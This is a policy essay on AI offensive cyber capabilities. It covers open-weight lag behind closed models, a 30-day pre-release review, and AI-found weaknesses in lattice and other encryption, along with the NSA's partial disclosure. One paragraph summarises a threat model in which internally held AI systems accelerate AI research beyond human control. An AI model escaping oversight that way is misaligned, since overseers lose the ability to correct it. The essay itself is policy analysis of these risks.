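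The Kimi K3 assessment of July 2026 allows a rough check on these figures. The news that Kimi K3 had finished the simulated attack "The Last Ones" came 107 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it, which suggests a lag of three and a half months. But this comparison overstates Kimi K3's ability, because its average of 17 steps was much closer to the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, than to Mythos Preview's 22. Measured against Opus 4.6, the lag is about five months, within UK AISI's range, assuming the testers gave the models similar limits.

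The estimate is based on only one network, and the lag may be longer for the most dangerous skills, since Kimi K3 never reached the final stage of ExploitBench.

### What a 30-day head start can achieve

Suppose a closed model is ready on 1 September and an open-weight model matches it four months later, on 1 January. If officials take the full 30 days that the June order allows, and nobody else uses the model during that time, the developer's partners start work on 1 October. They then have 92 days before attackers can download an equally capable model, instead of the 122 days they would have had without the review. The review therefore takes up about a quarter of their time. If the open-weight model arrives after seven months instead of four, the review takes up about a seventh.

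Officials can still use those 30 days to measure what the model does, look for weaknesses in the government's own systems, and warn the operators of power grids or hospitals about the worst ones. They can also find holes in the safeguards while the developer has time to close them. The review doesn't delay partners if it overlaps with the developer's own testing.

Thirty days is far too short to repair the world's software. Maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. If the partners reported their first flaws on 1 October, the 90 days would end on 30 December, two days before the open-weight model's release, and users would still have to install the patches. Six weeks into Project Glasswing, most of the open-source repairs were unfinished.

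The review also has no effect on the open-weight model. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI doesn't need the US government's permission to publish weights. Testers help an American developer strengthen its filters, but those filters protect only the model that developer hosts. Staged release can therefore give defenders a few months with each new capability, but it can't keep that capability from attackers permanently.

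American open-weight developers may need a test before release more than anyone, because they can't correct a mistake after releasing the weights. That makes a 30-day wait worthwhile. But officials generally left open-source companies out when they briefed developers on the new framework.

Keeping open-weight models from the public would have drawbacks too, since these models help those left off partner lists. A British bank still waiting for Mythos in July could have run Kimi K3, a weaker model from a Chinese developer, on its own computers without asking Anthropic or the White House. An American open-weight model might even suit the Pentagon. Its licence could still forbid some uses, but the department could retrain the model itself and keep using it without the developer's cooperation, though the model would be several months behind the best.

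## The cryptography findings of December 2026: knowledge from unreleased models

A developer can use an unreleased model to discover something that affects everyone else. An internal research version of Claude found a theoretical attack on two encryption standards, and Anthropic published the attack on 30 November 2026. Two days later the NSA announced that AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in encryption already in use, but it did not name the companies or the encryption.

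### From a workshop to a warning

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks and websites widely use a method called RSA, which is secure because it is hard to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. A powerful enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than an ordinary computer, could find them. Nobody has built one yet, but NIST has published "post-quantum" encryption standards that should resist such a machine. Two of the main standards use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

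Researchers learned of Anthropic's result after an MIT workshop on lattices in mid-November, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Over the next two weeks, people on social media turned it into a claim that AI had broken RSA-2048, the version that protects online banking. Martin calls that claim false in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

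The rumour peaked on 29 November, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. An Anthropic engineer drew attention to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, and hours later a workshop organiser renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". Elon Musk then posted that a few people had told him about an RSA break. Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into the rumour. It wasn't absurd, since another Anthropic engineer had used Claude in September to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge. But the break took thousands of powerful chips about ten days, and the work grows steeply as the number gets longer.

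On the evening of 30 November Anthropic published four papers. One describes how a quantum computer could attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two lattice standards. The results in the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. Anthropic said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems, but that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

On 2 December, the NSA warned of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems" in current use. It considered the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* The same day, the NSA signed a milder statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, in which the three agencies judged that the discoveries "do not present an immediate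 and widespread threat to that cryptography" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

Late that evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice and urged organisations to move to NIST's post-quantum standards "as soon as possible". Some copies of their statement list SpaceX as a ninth company, but Musk wrote that he had missed the request to include it, according to The Business Times' *‘Do not ignore this’*.

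### What the lattice paper changed

The simplest lattice is the set of points where the lines on graph paper cross. Two arrows are enough to describe it, because you can reach every point by adding copies of them. If the arrows are short and at right angles, finding the grid point nearest to any spot on the page is easy. If they are long and almost parallel, they can describe the same grid, but finding the nearest point takes much more work. A computer can still do this easily in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast way to do it in hundreds of dimensions.

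In a simplified scheme, the owner publishes the awkward arrows and keeps the convenient ones secret. A sender picks a grid point that stands for the message and sends a position slightly away from it. Only the owner can easily find the original grid point. ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures, use related but more elaborate puzzles.

Both standards also use lattices with a repeating structure, so a short key can describe a very large grid. This makes them fast enough for everyday use but gives attackers a pattern to exploit. Anthropic's attack presumably uses this pattern, because the review group found that the attack gave quantum computers no new advantage against less structured lattices. The group also found no new advantage for ordinary computers.

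The attack is harmless today because it takes an enormous number of steps even on small keys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best existing attack on a key of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps and the new one takes 2^(1000 + *n*/2). For a key of size 128, the existing attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one takes 2^1064, so nobody would use the new one. The two take the same number of steps at a size of 2,000, and the new attack is faster for larger keys. Cryptographers call such a method "galactic".

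The real figures are similarly extreme. According to the review group, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations even against the lowest security levels of the two standards. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) reports that the attack beats existing methods only at key sizes much larger than those in use. (At least one copy of NPR's story gives the requirement as "21000" quantum bits, which is almost certainly 2^1000 with a lost superscript.)

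Some reviewers have a stake in lattice-based cryptography. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that Vadim Lyubashevsky, who co-wrote the group's assessment, works at IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards. But the NCSC, the British cybersecurity agency, reached the same conclusion, and the papers are public, so anyone can check the reasoning.

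Human mathematicians had not independently checked the proofs when Anthropic published them. Anthropic supplied versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but only AI models had checked whether those statements matched the papers. An error in the attack paper would probably be good news for people who use encryption, but an error in one of the other three would remove some of the reassurance it provides.

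The review group expects researchers to make the attack more efficient, but whether they can ever make it practical is an open question. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* had pointed out how little research there had been into quantum attacks on lattices, so cryptographers had some reason to expect surprises. A serious break would be very disruptive because ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare's network. However, websites usually pair it with an older algorithm, so an attacker would have to break both. The group recommends pairing algorithms this way and using the highest security level a system can support.

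### The discovery that nobody has described

Anthropic's papers were probably not the reason for the NSA's warning. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery, in a story that also ran in Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, also said his company had been briefed on a matter separate from the papers, according to International Business Times UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*. The agencies have not confirmed this on the record. The official would not say which companies had disclosed weaknesses, so Anthropic may have made the other discovery too.

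The warning seems to have a real basis. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told reporters of a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use (CNA, *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*). He is the best public source so far because he gave his name, belongs to an agency with its own cryptographers, and was trying to calm people down.

The clues about which algorithms he meant are weak. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, is affected. The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to remove several methods that it had never approved for them, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. But it did not claim that anyone had broken these methods, and it suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot be upgraded yet. This would be strange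 advice if officials knew of a way to break RSA whatever the key size. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi thinks the warnings are serious, but in Cybernews' *No longer a drill* he treats the claim that AI has broken 256-bit elliptic curves as an unproven hypothesis.

Reuters could not reconcile the NSA's reference to a "significant threat" with the joint statement. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the two statements are about different questions. Spies already copy encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so a weakness can be serious long before anyone can use it. Suppose a hospital finishes replacing its encryption in 2031 and a patient's record has to stay private for 20 years. A spy who copies the record in 2030 can wait until 2050 for a way to read it.

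Povolny's explanation is plausible, but the agencies' joint statement also denied only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. That is consistent with an immediate threat to a few systems. International Business Times UK paraphrased the agencies as saying that the danger was neither immediate nor widespread, which is a stronger claim than they made.

### Who knew, and when

| | Anthropic's lattice attack | The undisclosed discovery |
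|---|---|---|
| Developer | Earlier in November | Date unknown |
| Outside cryptographers | From mid-November; the review group before publication | No public sign of a review |
| US government | Before 30 November | By 2 December |
| Other technology companies | No briefing reported | At least Cloudflare, by 2 December |
| Public | 30 November, in full | 2 December, existence only |

The review group had 21 members, according to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* Its members and the government saw drafts of the lattice papers, but Anthropic has not published the date it sent them. The British government knew enough about the other discovery by 3 December for Whitehouse to vouch for it. Even some of the companies briefed seem to have learned little. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026), a Turkish summary of reports in the Financial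 Times and elsewhere, says that these companies asked the government for more detail.

Everyone outside the developer depended on the developer to disclose both findings. Government testers may have had access to the internal Claude model, but no public account mentions such access. None of the December statements came from CAISI. Officials had reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its assessments.

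### Why rules about releases did not apply

Most rules and agreements on frontier models are tied to a model's release. Developers give CAISI their major new models before and after releasing them. The 30-day window in the June executive order ends when partners get a model, so it doesn't apply to a model that never goes to partners. The EU wants a full report on a model when it goes on the market. In October, Anthropic, OpenAI and others were still free to use an unreleased model for mathematics without triggering any of these provisions. On 3 December, officials set the first deadlines under the White House accord, but these concern auditors and internal controls, not discoveries.

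California's law comes closest to covering internal models, but developers normally send the state risk summaries every three months, so a summary could arrive long after a discovery. A weakness in encryption might also fall outside the law's definition of catastrophe, at least until someone used it.

Moving the tests earlier would help only partly. A tester with an internal model for 30 days could learn that it was very good at mathematics without finding out that the developer's staff had already used it to break something. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring any developer that finds a practical attack on widely used encryption to tell a named agency within, say, 72 hours, whichever model produced it. Developers and officials would argue about what counts as practical, but an imperfect definition would be better than leaving every disclosure decision to the developer.

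OpenAI provides a less alarming example of the same gap. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that an unreleased OpenAI system solved a famous problem with a million-dollar prize in early September. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, and warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. This was generous, and the public learned a lot about a model it could not use. But OpenAI chose what to publish, and readers would have had no way to know if it had withheld another manuscript for describing how to break a code.

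*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by Apollo Research, anticipated much of this when it warned that developers might keep their most capable systems for internal use. Its main concern was that such systems could speed up AI research beyond human control, or give a company great power without anyone noticing. It recommended that developers share information about these systems with governments and selected outsiders. The cryptography findings are a milder case, since people seem to have directed the research and the developers did tell the government. They still support Apollo's main point, because a model can affect the outside world without leaving the company.

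### Disclosing a flaw that has no patch

The customary 90-day wait before publishing a software flaw works because a maintainer can write a patch and send it to everyone. An encryption standard has no single maintainer, and thousands of organisations have to replace it in their own systems. Ninety days would be far too short for US agencies, which have until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods and until 2035 to finish.

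Anthropic had an easier case in July, when Claude Mythos, working with a human researcher, found a weakness in HAWK, a lattice-based signature method that NIST was considering as a standard. According to Anthropic, HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, and Mythos improved on the best known attack in 60 hours. Mythos found a hidden symmetry, a way of rearranging the lattice that leaves it looking the same, and used it as a shortcut. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack recovers the secret key, which would let an attacker forge signatures.

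The shortcut halved HAWK's effective key strength, so its users would need keys twice as long for the same security, CyberScoop reported. If an attack on a key once took 2^128 steps, it would now take 2^64, the square root of that number. HAWK's developer withdrew it the day after Anthropic's announcement, according to a news summary on fast-feed. Nobody had to wait for a patch, because HAWK was still only a candidate standard.

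Anthropic also published an attack on weakened versions of AES, an encryption standard in use since 2001. Cryptographers study weakened versions to gauge the safety margin of the full cipher.

The NSA faced a similar problem when academics began to publish serious work on cryptography in the 1970s. At its request, the American Council on Education convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, which proposed in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The NSA could ask for deletions or a delay but would have to give reasons, and a small committee would advise on disagreements. Researchers could still publish whatever they liked. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he opposed any restraint on such research. The NSA then adopted this approach and reviewed papers that researchers chose to submit.

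Like the 1981 review, the present arrangement seems to rest on goodwill and gives the NSA early notice of results. But the 1981 review dealt with papers, so it began only when an author wanted to publish. It did not matter much if an academic left a result unpublished. A developer that withholds a result still has the model that found it, and other employees can ask the model the same question. Thieves could take the result or the model. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the same worry about any code-breaking methods that AI companies discover.

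The NSA may now want more than early notice. According to Sabah's summary, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their encryption research or limit it to small teams. Neither the companies nor the NSA had confirmed this by 4 December. If the report is right, the request went further than the 1981 proposal, which let researchers continue their work.

A short pause in the search for weaknesses could make sense while officials work out who needs a warning. A long pause would be a mistake, because it would leave that search to people who would not follow an NSA request. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so others may soon be able to find the same weaknesses. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models "should be encouraged" to try to break cryptography, because surviving such attempts makes it trustworthy.

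### What partial disclosure achieved

The NSA revealed that a weakness existed but kept the details secret. The warning already seems to have sped up some repairs. Cloudflare moved its deadline for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027. Many other organisations needed a push. ITPro cites a report that only 27% of companies were on course to adopt post-quantum protection in time. The NSA deserves some credit for warning anyone, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones and so had a reason to keep quiet and use the weakness itself.

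A company with a limited budget still doesn't know what to replace first. Cryptocurrency prices fell after the companies' statement, and Bitcoin came close to a two-year low, although nobody had shown that its encryption was unsafe. The announcement may also have helped attackers a little, because someone who knows a weakness exists will search longer before giving up.

Anthropic's silence about the earlier rumours over its papers is harder to excuse. Cybernews reports that experts criticised the company for it. Kobeissi had posted before the papers came out that the result did not concern RSA, and Anthropic could have said the same in one sentence. Its share price rose 15% amid the rumours, according to Metz. A listed company should be quick to correct a false story that makes its product look more powerful, though the rise doesn't prove that Anthropic stayed quiet for the money. Anthropic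 could reply that if it denied every false rumour, people would take its silence about the next one as confirmation. That worry is fair when a company has a dangerous secret to protect, but it is a weak defence here because Anthropic was about to publish the result and considered it harmless.

Mistakes come to light faster when results are published than when they are kept secret. In April 2024 Yilei Chen, a cryptographer in Beijing, publicly claimed a much more damaging quantum attack on lattices, and other researchers found a fatal error within about a week. If a developer had shown the same claim only to officials, the government might have spent months preparing for an attack that didn't work.

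Researchers can provide part of this benefit without publishing an attack. In March 2026 Google released estimates of the quantum computing resources needed to attack the encryption behind cryptocurrencies. It withheld the design of the attack but let outsiders check the estimates by publishing a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that you know something without revealing it (sysdesign-wiki's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) quotes Google's explanation). The agencies and companies offered nothing comparable in December, so the public has only Whitehouse's word that the discovery is valid. Prince said that the researchers had given industry time to act before any techniques became public, but nobody has announced how long.
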